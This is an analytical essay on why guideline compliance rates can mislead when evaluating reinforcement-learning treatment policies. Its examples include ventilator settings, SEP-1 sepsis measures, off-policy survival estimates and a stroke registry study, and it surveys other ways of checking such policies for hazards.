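Cases written from guidelines have a different state distribution from real patients. MEGA-CDP has one case for each path through a guideline, so rare paths count as much as common ones. Suppose a guideline has ten paths and 90% of patients follow the same one. A model that fails only on that path would score 90% on the benchmark but comply for 10% of patients.

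The written cases are also tidier than hospital records. Each MEGA-CDP case is supposed to contain all the information the guideline requires and lead to exactly one decision. Real records have gaps and contradictions, and many patients have several diseases.

Lu and colleagues also tested their system on 1,000 lung cancer cases for which clinicians had written the treatment plans. With Qwen3-8B, the system that reached 96% on MEGA-CDP identified the exact stage in only about 31% of these cases. A wrong stage can make the program follow the wrong branch of the guideline even if the rules are perfect. On the English cases, agreement with the clinicians' plans scored 62.5 out of 100 when the system received the correct stage and 55.8 when it had to work out the stage itself. These scores measure agreement with clinicians, so they aren't compliance rates either.

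Training on a benchmark can make its scores even less representative. The GUIDER version of Qwen3-14B beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 12.5 points on MedGUIDE, but scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests that were not part of its training (1.9 against 2.8 out of 5 on questions about NICE recommendations, and 2.4 against 2.6 on CancerGUIDE). MedGUIDE averages 141 questions per decision tree, so unless Bhatt and Zitnik kept whole trees out of training, many test questions probably followed paths the model had already learned.

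If researchers publish a compliance rate for each path through the guideline, a hospital can reweight those rates to match its own mix of patients. It would still have to test the model on its own records to find out how the model handles missing and contradictory information.

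## What can a policy that scores 100% still get wrong?

The ventilator policy that den Hengst and colleagues trained with an action filter follows the encoded rules at every decision. But it often chooses settings below the minimums in ARDSNet's guideline, and it can't choose some of the settings the guideline recommends for the sickest patients.

The study plots how often each range of settings was chosen in 28,261 test decisions. The percentages below are calculated from those counts and don't appear in the study.

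| Setting | Clinicians | Deterministic policy without a filter | Fully compliant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume below 5 ml/kg | 1.6% | 18.5% | 14.2% |
| 5 to 7.5 ml/kg | 31.4% | 41.1% | 46.8% |
| 7.5 to 10 ml/kg | 48.3% | 22.5% | 39.0% |
| 10 ml/kg or more | 18.7% | 17.9% | 0% |
| PEEP below 5 | 1.7% | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| PEEP of 11 or more | 3.6% | 5.9% | 0% |

### Breaths that are too small

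The filter removed all tidal volumes of 10 ml/kg or more but had little effect on very small ones, because the encoded rules have an upper limit but no lower one. The compliant policy chose less than 5 ml/kg almost nine times as often as the clinicians did.

Some of these choices may be reasonable. ARDSNet's minimum is 4 ml/kg, and Peine and colleagues note that some severely ill patients may benefit from unusually gentle ventilation. But the compliant policy chose less than 2.5 ml/kg in 512 decisions, while the clinicians did so in only two. Part of every breath only fills the airways, where the body absorbs no oxygen, so very small breaths may bring little fresh air to the lungs.

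The preference for small breaths probably comes from the learning method or the records. VentAI, which learned from the same database without a guideline, also chose breaths below 5 ml/kg about 7 percentage points more often than the clinicians did. Removing the two lowest volume bins would have prevented the compliant policy from choosing such small breaths and left 36 of the 72 allowed actions.

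The low PEEP settings have a different cause. The filter allows any PEEP from 0 to 5 when FiO2 is below 50%, so even a PEEP of 0 counts as compliant. The filter stopped the policy from combining a PEEP below 5 with higher oxygen levels, but at lower oxygen levels the policy chose a PEEP below 5 more often, 3,523 times with the filter compared with 2,634 without it. VentAI chose a PEEP below 5 about 27% less often than the clinicians did, so learning from these records doesn't inevitably lead to low settings.

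### The lowest setting for everything

In 148 decisions, the compliant policy almost certainly chose the lowest bin for all three settings at once: a tidal volume below 2.5 ml/kg, a PEEP below 5 and an FiO2 of 20% to 30%, which is close to ordinary air. Yousuf and colleagues warn that setting tidal volume and FiO2 too low together could cause a severe lack of oxygen and damage organs.

In the lowest FiO2 bin, 148 decisions have the lowest PEEP and 148 have the lowest tidal volume. The other 280 decisions in that bin have a PEEP of 5 to 7, the same number as under the unfiltered policy. The simplest explanation is that the filter left those 280 unchanged and added 148 decisions with the lowest value for all three settings, but this is an inference because the plots don't show the three settings together. None of the clinicians' decisions in that bin had a PEEP or a tidal volume below 5.

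A programming detail could explain these choices. If clinicians never used any of the 72 allowed actions in some cluster of patient conditions, the program has no data on them there, so they all keep the same starting value. Many programs break ties by taking the first item in the list, which could well be the lowest setting for everything. The study's rules called for the fallback policy in such cases, but the program may have treated untested actions as available.

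Whatever the cause, the compliance rate could not reveal the problem, because the combination is in the allowed set. Yousuf and colleagues removed combinations that never occur in the records. Their method would have excluded this combination if no clinician in the training data had chosen it either.

### Recommended settings that the filter forbids

If the 72 allowed actions are the ones inferred earlier from the study's plots, the filter never allows a PEEP of 11 or more.

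ARDSNet's original table has 17 pairs of FiO2 and PEEP. Ten of them have a PEEP of 12 or more and would count as violations. These include every pair with an FiO2 of 0.8 or higher, so a clinician who followed the table exactly for a patient needing that much oxygen would break the encoded rules at every decision.

For patients on a lot of oxygen (FiO2 of 55% or more), clinicians chose a PEEP of at least 11 in 359 of 3,831 decisions, or 9.4%. The unfiltered policy did so in 8.7% of its decisions at that oxygen level, and the compliant policy never did. den Hengst and colleagues say that the compliant policy avoids extreme settings, but those settings include the ones the guideline recommends for these patients.

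The reconstructed set also omits a common combination that the written ranges allow, an FiO2 of 50% to 55% with a PEEP of 5 to 7. The encoded range covers FiO2 from 40% to 60% with PEEP from 4 to 8. Clinicians chose the omitted combination in 5,588 decisions, a fifth of the total, and all of these count as violations.

Adding the missing pair to the allowed set would raise the clinicians' score from 48–60% to 67–76%. The compliant policy would still score higher, but its lead would be much smaller.

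The compliant policy scores 100% by the program's rules but at most 91.5% by the ranges the researchers wrote. In 2,411 of its decisions, or 8.5%, it chose a pair of bins in which no setting satisfies the written ranges. In 1,389 of these, it combined an FiO2 of 45% to 50% with a PEEP of 9 to 11, although the written ranges allow a PEEP of at most 8 for that much oxygen.

### A bin is not yet a treatment

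A ventilator needs an exact tidal volume, so somebody has to turn "7.5 to 10 ml/kg" into a number. The compliant policy chose this bin in 39% of its decisions, and the encoded limit of 8.5 lies inside it. How often the patient would receive a tidal volume within the limit depends on the conversion:

| Value used for the bin from 7.5 to 10 ml/kg | Decisions within the limit of 8.5 |
|---|---|
| Always 8 ml/kg | 100% |
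| A random value from the bin | 77% |
| The midpoint, 8.75 ml/kg | 61% |

Yousuf and colleagues tested how much such conversions matter. They took a policy that picks exact settings, sorted its choices into bins and converted the bins back into numbers. They then scored how closely the result resembled treatment in the records, given the patient's condition, with higher scores meaning a closer match. The original settings scored −0.4. The score fell to −36 using the most common value in each bin, −619 using the average value and −2,453 using a random value. The conversion can therefore change a policy a great deal after researchers have finished evaluating it, though these scores measure only resemblance to the records and don't show that patients would be harmed.

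A clinician could choose the exact value by looking at the patient, which may work better than a fixed conversion. But Yousuf and colleagues worry that showing clinicians a range could lead them to choose a poor value within it.

### The same setting for every patient

A policy that gives every patient the same allowed settings scores 100% in the ventilator study, although it needs no patient measurements or training. For example, an FiO2 of 40%, a PEEP of 5 and a tidal volume of 6 ml/kg may suit a patient recovering from routine surgery, but these settings could kill a patient with severe pneumonia who needs 80% oxygen.

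A policy that ignores the patient's state can score 100% even when the guideline's rules depend on that state, as long as the rules allow the same action in every state. In the earlier example with three plateau pressures, the guideline allowed larger breaths at lower pressures, but it allowed 6 ml/kg at all three. "Always 6 ml/kg" would therefore score 100%, while a learned policy that took the pressure into account scored 75%.

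Researchers can calculate the score of the best fixed policy and publish it next to the compliance rate:

F = the largest value of Σ d(s) C(a | s) for any action a.

The sum is the share of states, weighted by how often they occur, in which action a is allowed. Suppose a guideline requires a PEEP of at least 10 for the 30% of patients with the stiffest lungs and at most 8 for everyone else. The best fixed policy always picks a PEEP of 8 or less and scores 70%. A learned policy that scores 72% shows little sign of adapting to the patient, but one that scores 95% must be adapting. In the ventilator study, F is 100%, so even a perfect compliance rate isn't evidence that a policy responds to the patient's condition.

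The study's compliant policy does vary its settings. Its most common pair of FiO2 and PEEP bins accounts for 12% of its decisions, compared with 33% for the clinicians' most common pair. This variation is visible in the counts of chosen settings but not in the compliance rate, which would be the same if the policy never varied them.

### Allowed steps that add up to bad treatment

A policy that varies its settings can also change them too often or too abruptly. For the two patients whose treatment Peine and colleagues traced, VentAI would have changed the settings 23 and 25 times in 72 hours, while the clinicians changed them 16 and 5 times. Those 72 hours contain 18 four-hour steps, so VentAI would have made more than one change per step on average, counting each of the three settings separately.

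Suppose a patient's condition lies on the border between two clusters. In one, the policy picks an FiO2 of 40% and a PEEP of 5, and in the other, an FiO2 of 50% and a PEEP of 10. Slight changes in heart rate could move the patient back and forth between the clusters. The PEEP might then double and halve every few hours, although the guideline allows each setting.

Peine and colleagues see VentAI's frequent changes as a possible advantage. They cite an animal study in which varying the size and rate of breaths affected how well the lungs worked. The study is weak evidence that patients would benefit from new ventilator settings every four hours. A rule could limit how far a setting may move in one step, but it would need an exception for emergencies, when a sudden change may be what the patient needs.

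A policy can also score 100% and still treat patients too late. Suppose a guideline recommends an antibiotic within an hour of diagnosis, but the encoded rules specify only which antibiotics are allowed. A policy that waits six hours and then orders an allowed antibiotic breaks no rule. If "wait" is also an allowed action, each decision to wait counts as compliant.

Doses that are each acceptable can also add up to a harmful total. If the rules allow up to a litre of fluid every four hours, a policy can give 12 litres in two days, more than the 10 litres of accumulated fluid that Festor and colleagues used in one of their sepsis hazards. To catch this, the state has to include the total given so far, and the rule has to limit that total.

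### Treatments the policy never gives

A policy that scores 100% can still fail by omission. The ventilator policy chooses ventilator settings, but none of its 343 actions is to test whether the patient can breathe alone. If a patient has been ready to come off the ventilator for two days, the policy can keep choosing allowed settings and score 100% throughout.

Yousuf and colleagues list lung injury, infection and a weakened diaphragm among the risks of staying on a ventilator too long. Their policy earns up to one point an hour for safe measurements, so it could gain points by prolonging treatment. To prevent this, they subtract one point for every hour on the ventilator. A compliance rate calculated per decision has no such penalty, so an unnecessary day on the ventilator adds six more compliant decisions.

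Researchers can measure omissions separately by counting how often the guideline required an action and how often the policy took it in time. If 100 patients were due a breathing test and the policy ordered none, its omission rate is 100%, whatever its compliance rate. This measure applies only if the policy is responsible for ordering the test. If clinicians are responsible, researchers need to check that clinicians still order it when a computer is choosing the settings.

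### Dangerous choices that barely change the average

If the researchers had noticed the 148 decisions with every setting at its lowest and added a rule against them, the policy's compliance rate would have fallen only from 100% to 99.5%. But no treatment in the study had more than 20 decisions, so the 148 must have come from at least eight treatments. If the policy's decisions had been carried out, eight or more patients could have been left without enough oxygen for four hours or longer.

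Rounding can hide such choices. In a test set of 28,261 decisions, a policy could make 141 forbidden choices and still have a published rate of 100% if the researchers round to the nearest whole number. The ventilator policy's filter makes forbidden choices impossible, so its 100% is exact, but readers can't assume this for every policy with that score. At scores this high, the number of violations is more informative than the percentage, and clinicians can review each violation if there are only a few.

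When a policy has no violations, clinicians can instead review the choices it makes that clinicians rarely make. In the ventilator study, a list of settings that the policy chose but clinicians almost never did would probably have included the 148 decisions. Some rare choices may improve on current practice, so the list should be a starting point for discussion with clinicians rather than another set of forbidden actions.

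### Ruling out hazards or choosing the best treatment

One could argue that most of these cases hold the compliance rate to too high a standard, because the filter is meant to rule out known hazards and the learning program is meant to find the best treatment among the remaining options. Den Hengst and colleagues describe their method in roughly this way, as combining knowledge from guidelines with experience from clinical practice.

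This is a good answer to the case of the fixed setting. An estimate of patients' outcomes should reveal the problem with a policy that gives everyone the same treatment, so the guideline isn't needed for that. It is also a fair answer when a policy picks 7 ml/kg for a patient who would do slightly better on 6, because a guideline that allows both is meant to leave that choice open.

The reply doesn't justify allowing very small breaths or low PEEP. These are known hazards, and ARDSNet's guideline sets minimums for both, but the encoded rules or the bins let the policy go below them. The reply also doesn't justify a filter that rules out recommended high pressures. Delays, accumulated doses and missed tests can also be known hazards, but the check misses them because it looks at one action at a time.

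The division of labour also requires a reliable way to choose among the allowed actions. There was almost no direct evidence from patients that the fully compliant deterministic policy chose well, so we can't count on the outcome estimate to detect errors that the filter misses.

Combining several kinds of restriction would help. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their policy may still propose unsafe actions that occur in the records. They plan to identify such patterns with clinicians and to add national and international ventilation guidelines. For the ventilator policy, a guideline with upper and lower limits would remove the smallest breaths, and a check against the records could remove combinations that no clinician has tried.

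## Does a high compliance rate show that a policy is safe for patients?

A high compliance rate shows that a policy follows the encoded rules, but by itself it doesn't show that the policy is safe, because following those rules may not improve patients' outcomes. A randomised trial provides good evidence that one rule in the ventilator study, the limit on the size of breaths, improves outcomes. Researchers have not found good evidence that a set of sepsis rules US hospitals have reported on since 2015 has any effect on deaths.

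### A rule that saved lives in a trial

The limit on tidal volume comes from the ARDSNet trial, *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000). Researchers randomly assigned patients with ARDS or a milder form of lung injury to breaths that started at either 12 or 6 ml/kg. The limit on plateau pressure was 50 with the larger breaths and 30 with the smaller ones. The researchers stopped the trial after 861 patients because the death rate was clearly lower with smaller breaths, at 31.0% compared with 39.8%, or about one fewer death for every 11 patients.

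The trial assigned tidal volumes at random, so differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the difference in outcomes. Strong evidence therefore supports a policy that lowers the tidal volume of such patients from 12 to 6 ml/kg.

The evidence is weaker for the rule that den Hengst and colleagues encoded. The trial's two groups received averages of 6.2 and 11.8 ml/kg over the first three days, and the encoded limit of 8.5 lies between them. We can't tell from the trial whether a policy that always picks 8 ml/kg protects patients as well as one that picks 6. The trial also changed the volume and the pressure limit together, whereas the encoded rule forbids only large volumes. Clinicians in the ventilator data already averaged 8.4 ml/kg, so lowering the volume to 7 would be a much smaller change than the one the trial tested. It would also affect a different group of patients, since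 many ventilated patients don't have ARDS.

### Sepsis rules with no clear effect on deaths

SEP-1 is a list of steps, including antibiotics and fluids, that US hospitals should complete within three or six hours for patients with severe sepsis. Care counts as compliant only if it includes every required step. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, first required hospitals to report their compliance, then announced in 2023 that it would tie payments to compliance.

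Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed 12 studies that compared deaths after compliant and noncompliant care. Five found a benefit in at least some patients and seven did not. None of the 12 was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated none as having a low risk of bias.

The studies that found a benefit also differ on who benefits. One found fewer deaths only among patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, and another only among patients without it. The largest of these studies, with 245,740 Medicare patients, estimated that compliance lowered the risk of death by 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 6.0). Its large sample makes the interval narrow but doesn't remove bias. Another study, of 252,599 Medicare patients, found no link between a hospital's compliance and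 its patients' deaths.

The table shows results from three of the studies before and after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. An odds ratio below 1 favours compliant care, and an interval that includes 1 means the difference could be due to chance.

| Patients | Deaths with compliant care | Deaths with noncompliant care | After adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
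| 6,404 in four hospitals | 16.6% | 19.5% | Difference of 0.1 percentage points (−2.4 to 2.6) |
| 851 | 11.0% | 18.4% | Odds ratio 0.74 (0.46 to 1.18) |
| 977 in 34 hospitals | 35.7% | 24.8% | Odds ratio 0.72 (0.47 to 1.10) |

In the first two studies, patients whose care followed the guideline died less often, but the difference shrank after adjustment. In the third, they died more often, probably because staff treated the sickest patients most thoroughly. This is *confounding*, where another factor, here severity of illness, affects both treatment and outcome. It can make compliance look better or worse than it is.

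CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes another study with the same pattern. Patients whose care didn't comply were older and had more coexisting diseases and more complicated symptoms. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, compliance was no longer associated with lower mortality. An early death can also cause noncompliance, because a patient who dies in the first hour can't receive a treatment due in the third.

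Comparing deaths before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1 avoids sorting patients by the care they received. Ford and colleagues found five such studies. Only one found fewer deaths, and it didn't account for whether mortality was already falling. In a study of 51,810 patients in 11 hospitals, the estimated change in mortality was 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.1. *Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure Criteria Do Not Improve Outcomes* (Sharma, 2021) points out that care in these hospitals followed the rules more closely after SEP-1 was adopted, but survival didn't improve.

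SEP-1 could still be useful, because the interval includes a reduction in mortality of almost one percentage point. With 1.7 million cases of sepsis a year in the US, that would be about 15,000 lives saved annually. But a hospital's high SEP-1 compliance doesn't show that its patients are safer.

Researchers who study learned policies could make the same mistake with their own data if they found that patients whose recorded ventilator settings fell within the allowed set died less often, and presented this as proof that the set is safe. Patients with healthier lungs are easier to keep within the limits and more likely to survive anyway.

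### When departing from a guideline is right

A guideline can recommend something harmful. After a trial in one Belgian hospital found fewer deaths with tight control of blood sugar, several professional bodies recommended tight control in intensive care. The NICE-SUGAR trial (2009) then randomly assigned 6,104 patients to either a tight target of 4.5 to 6 mmol/L or a limit of 10 mmol/L. After 90 days, 27.5% of the patients with the tight target had died, compared with 24.9% of the others.

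If a policy had followed the tight target perfectly, we would expect about 26 more deaths per 1,000 similar patients than with the looser limit. A policy that had learned to avoid the tight target would have had a low compliance rate in 2008, even though its choices would have been better.

Guidelines that are each sound for one disease can also be unsuitable in combination. Boyd and colleagues (2005) applied single-disease guidelines to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, diabetes, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic lung disease. She would have had to take 12 medicines and follow a complicated daily routine, and a drug for one disease could have made another worse. A policy could score 100% on each of the five guidelines and still give her a treatment plan that few doctors would choose.

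Other good reasons to depart from a guideline are specific to one patient. A dying patient may want comfort rather than aggressive treatment, or a patient may have reacted badly to a drug at another hospital. REBEL EM's *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality* quotes Ford and colleagues, who worry that an all-or-nothing rule "may disempower clinicians from providing personalized care".

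A violation rate counts justified and unjustified violations alike. To separate them, researchers could give clinicians a sample of the policy's violations and ask whether the patient's condition justified each one. The reviewers shouldn't know whether the patient survived, because it is easier to find fault with a decision after a death. They also need the full medical record, since the state the policy receives often leaves out reasons such as the patient's wishes. If the reason for a justified violation is missing from the state, though, the policy was right only by chance and would probably make the same choice for a similar patient without that reason.

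### Looking for hazards before looking at scores

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao arranges the evidence for a policy in six steps. Researchers first check whether they have described the medical problem correctly, then whether the records allow a fair comparison of treatments. Next, they estimate how patients would fare under the policy and check whether the estimate holds under different assumptions. Finally, they test the policy in practice and keep monitoring it after its introduction. Later steps depend on earlier ones but don't replace them. Zhao wants researchers to document at the first step which safety rules the policy must never break, so a compliance rate can be meaningful only if they did that step well.

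Hazard analysis is a systematic way to find those rules. It starts with a harm and works backwards to everything that could cause it. For a ventilated patient, one harm is a dangerous lack of oxygen. The policy could cause it by choosing too low an FiO2, but so could a sensor that has slipped off the patient's finger, a six-hour-old blood test that the program treats as current, or advice that arrives after the patient has deteriorated. For each cause, the team looks for a safeguard, such as a limit, an alarm or a rule that stops the program from giving advice when a measurement is too old.

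A compliance rate covers only the low FiO2 setting. The four sepsis hazards that Festor and colleagues defined also cover only bad dose choices made with correct information about the patient. A hazard analysis can show that a safeguard is missing, but not how often the hazard occurs or whether patients would live longer under the policy.

### Estimating survival from old records

Off-policy evaluation addresses the question about survival. One of its main methods, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's choices. If patient i has weight wᵢ and outcome Rᵢ, the policy's estimated average outcome is:

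V = Σ wᵢ Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If three patients have weights of 4, 1 and 0, and only the first survived, the estimated survival rate is 4/5, or 80%, although the observed rate is one in three. Calculating the weights also requires the probability that clinicians would choose each treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a separate program to predict this probability, then resamples the data 10,000 times to see how much the estimate varies.

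The other main method, *fitted Q evaluation*, predicts outcomes by working back from the end of treatment. Suppose 80% of patients in one state survive after the treatment the policy would choose there, and 60% do in another. If an earlier treatment leads half of patients to each state, its predicted survival rate is 70%.

According to *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, importance sampling gives highly variable estimates when the policy differs a lot from what clinicians did. Fitted Q evaluation tends to rank policies better. But both methods can be wrong in the same way if clinicians know something that isn't in the records.

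Suppose 2,000 patients all look the same in the records, but half are severely ill, which the clinicians can see at the bedside.

| Group | Number treated | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mildly ill patients | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 severely ill patients | 900 | 40% | 60% |

Of the 1,000 treated patients, 365 die, compared with 105 of the 1,000 untreated patients. Importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation would both estimate a death rate of 36.5% for a policy that treats everyone and 10.5% for a policy that treats no one. In truth, 22.5% of patients would die if everyone were treated and 32.5% if no one were.

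The two methods agree here but are both badly wrong, so Zhao regards agreement between methods as a useful check but not proof. A compliance check could catch this error if the guideline recommends treatment for these patients.

Value estimates for sepsis policies have also proved unreliable in practice. *Position* (2024), which calls for a critical reassessment of the field, draws on more than 17,000 evaluations with a public sepsis dataset. Results varied greatly with the choice of score and the way researchers set up the problem, and random policies sometimes did better than learned ones. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* reports policies that looked sensible, giving more vasopressor when blood pressure was low, but the estimates of their value varied widely and had overlapping confidence intervals. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with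 Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) omits such estimates because they may fail to separate obviously good sepsis policies from obviously bad ones.

Some researchers combine such an estimate with a measure of agreement with clinicians. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), a study of children on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, merges a fitted Q estimate and the rate of disagreement with clinicians into a "Performance-Safety Balance Score". Calling agreement "safety" assumes that the clinicians' decisions were safe, and the score doesn't distinguish a harmless disagreement from a fatal one.

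### A stroke policy that seemed to help

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested whether a promising estimate would hold up. The study used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients, and its main analysis covers the 44,894 admitted after a 2018 guideline update. The policies chose among six drug strategies, mostly aimed at preventing new clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

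These policies followed the encoded guideline rules completely. An action filter enforced four of these rules, including one against relying on antiplatelet drugs alone in patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that calls for anticoagulants. Without the filter, the learned policy would have broken the rules 6% of the time.

At first, the policy also seemed to improve on doctors' decisions. The study measured outcomes on a disability scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), on which one point corresponds to 0.167 in the policy's score. The policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors under fitted Q evaluation. The difference rose to 0.0101 when the reward also included a penalty for getting worse in the first days. The p-value of 0.0002 made this look like a real effect, although it amounts to only about 0.06 of a disability point per patient.

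It also passed a common test for confounding, the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The E-value was about 18, so only an implausibly strong factor could explain this result away.

Rhee then corrected the reward for how ill patients were at admission. A program predicted each patient's disability from information available at that point, without knowing the treatment. The policy earned credit only if the patient did better than predicted. For early deterioration, a similar correction reduced the policy's lead to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291). For disability after one year, a lead of 0.0133 became a deficit of 0.0004.

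Rhee concludes that the original reward had mixed up the patient's initial condition with the effect of treatment. If fitted Q evaluation had accounted perfectly for that condition, the correction would not have changed the difference between the policy's score and the doctors' score, because both are estimated for the same patients and the correction subtracts the same prediction from each. The fall in that difference therefore suggests that the method hadn't fully accounted for how ill patients were. Some of the fall may have another cause, because the corrected reward also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for patients with little or no disability.

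The study doesn't rule out a small benefit. Rhee estimates that the correction could hide up to 27% of a real effect, and the final interval includes an advantage of 0.007, or 0.04 of a disability point. There was also little room for improvement, because more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation already received anticoagulants. But a policy that followed the guideline rules and had a p-value of 0.0002 turned out to have no reliable advantage over the doctors.

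Importance sampling couldn't answer the question, because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the records. For the whole group, that would be about as much information as 94 patients provide.

### Reading what the policy would do to one patient

Doctors can often spot an implausible estimate by looking at individual patients. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) developed a way to choose which cases to review. They used the records of 20,090 intensive care stays to rebuild the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy that Festor and colleagues later checked for hazards. They then selected cases where the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than usual care, and cases where the model predicted a surprisingly good outcome. For each case, they compared the patient's medical notes with five simulated courses of treatment under the policy.

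One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Clinicians most often gave patients in her state about 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs.

The likely reason is that only six patients in the training data had received that treatment in that state, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. If the aggressive treatment were no better than the common one, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived. The learning program did not adjust for sample size, so it ranked the treatment with 100% survival above the one with 92%.

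Other cases resembled hers. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which clinicians had least often chosen the action the policy recommended. In 99 of them, the most common treatment included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87.

Another patient, who had pneumonia and advanced lung cancer, collapsed and later died. In all five simulations he survived for at least 90 days, although the policy changed only his fluids and vasopressors, which don't treat cancer. The state may not include diagnoses like his, in which case the model can't distinguish him from a patient with a curable infection.

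The simulations also moved patients out of intensive care far too early. Among simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended while the patient was still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them before they leave. Ji and colleagues traced part of the problem to the handling of long stays. The records stopped after 20 steps, and the program counted the patient as having left at that point, so it learned that even very sick patients might leave at any moment.

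A guideline check could easily miss these errors. The four hazards that Festor and colleagues defined don't include giving an unnecessary vasopressor, below the maximum dose, to a patient with normal blood pressure. The expectation that a patient with lung cancer will recover isn't an action, so no set of allowed actions could exclude it. But if that expectation is wrong, the estimated survival rate that researchers publish next to the compliance rate is wrong too.

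Ji and colleagues deliberately picked extreme cases for review, so the share of bad recommendations among them is a poor estimate of the policy's overall rate. Doctors may also reject a good recommendation because it is unfamiliar. Reading cases is best for finding faults that researchers can then count in the full data, as Ji and colleagues did with the early discharges.

### Changing one measurement at a time

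Researchers can also test a policy on hypothetical patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes an audit that makes controlled changes to a patient's measurements, based on clinical guidelines, to see how the policy responds. For instance, a researcher could lower the recorded blood pressure step by step and check that the policy doesn't reduce treatment as the patient gets worse.

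The audit is meant to catch an error that a policy can learn from records of end-of-life care. When a dying patient's family agrees to stop aggressive treatment, the records show a very sick patient receiving falling doses. A policy that copies clinicians can learn from this to withdraw treatment from very sick patients who could still recover. The usual score, the average squared difference between the policy's choices and the clinicians', doesn't reveal the error because the policy is doing what the clinicians did. A compliance rate averaged over all patients might also hide it if such patients are rare.

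Full simulations also show what happens after the policy's choices, so they can reveal delays, swings in dosage and harmful total doses that a check of single decisions would miss. But a policy may score well because of a mistake in the simulator, as the simulated discharges of patients on vasopressors show.

### Trying the policy in a hospital

In a silent trial, where nobody sees the program's advice, researchers can find out whether measurements arrive in time, how often the filter intervenes and how often the policy disagrees with the clinicians. They can show the disagreements to doctors within days, while the reasons for a decision are still fresh. The advice doesn't affect treatment, so patients are at no extra risk, but the trial also can't show whether they would do better or worse if the advice were used.

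When clinicians do see the advice, Zhao points out that they may accept, change, delay or ignore it, so the resulting policy is a joint one. Suppose a policy complies with the guideline 99% of the time and clinicians comply 60% of the time on their own. If they follow the advice in half of all decisions, regardless of what it is, patients receive compliant care about 80% of the time. Clinicians who reject mainly bad advice would do better, but those too busy to question it might let the most dangerous mistakes through.

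A controlled trial is the most direct way to show that patients benefit, but it usually has to be large. If 30% of patients die with normal care and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27%, they need about 7,100 patients. About 900 would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the ARDSNet trial.

Early trials of learned policies can be too small to reveal much about rare harms. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a study of insulin treatment in intensive care, cites a 2023 proof-of-concept trial that used reinforcement learning to treat type 2 diabetes in only 16 patients. A trial of this size can show that a system works on a hospital ward and whether blood sugar moves in the right direction. But even if none of the 16 patients has a dangerous episode of low blood sugar, the true risk could be as high as 17%.

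Prospective studies should also report compliance, ideally separately for the policy's unfiltered recommendations, the recommendations clinicians saw and the treatment patients received. If patients do badly, researchers could then tell whether the policy gave bad advice, clinicians changed good advice, or everyone followed a guideline that doesn't work for these patients.

### A minimum standard or an obstacle to better care?

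Compliance is hard to argue against as a minimum standard. A hospital has little reason to test a policy that gives patients a drug they are allergic to, however high the policy's estimated survival rate. Zhao argues that such exclusions shouldn't be enforced only through large penalties during training, because the policy may still violate them when a higher reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty. Festor and colleagues still found thousands of unsafe decisions after adding a penalty. A filter prevents the policy from trading a penalty for a higher reward by removing the excluded treatments from its options.

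A compliance rate can also be calculated before anyone has used the learned policy. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which has warned that SEP-1 may lead to overuse of antibiotics, wants to replace it with measures of patients' outcomes, and five other professional organisations agree. This is reasonable for hospitals, which can count how many of their patients die. An unused policy has no deaths to count, and the alternative to a compliance rate is often an estimate as fragile as the one in the stroke study.

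Compliance may also help clinicians trust a policy, because advice from a computer is easier to accept when it stays within a familiar protocol, and a doctor can check at the bedside that it does. But a compliance rate doesn't measure trust, and trust is useful only if the advice is good. Clinicians who know that a policy is "guideline compliant" may check its advice less carefully, which is dangerous if it picks a treatment that the guideline allows but that is unsuitable for the patient.

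Critics can reply that a compliance rate may favour the wrong policy. Researchers use learning to find treatments that are better than current practice, but a filter that enforces the guideline rules out any improvement that departs from it. A filter that enforced tight control of blood sugar would have blocked looser control, which turned out to be better. Even if the guideline is right, the filter may encode it incorrectly. The ventilator filter, for example, excludes the high pressures that ARDSNet recommends. If hospitals choose between policies by their compliance rates, developers also have a reason to prefer rules that are easy to satisfy.

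Whether a policy should be forced to follow a rule depends largely on the rule. A ban on giving a drug to patients who are allergic to it has few exceptions, so a filter should enforce it. ARDSNet marks its table of oxygen and pressure settings "not required", so it is better for a clinician to review cases where the policy departs from the table.

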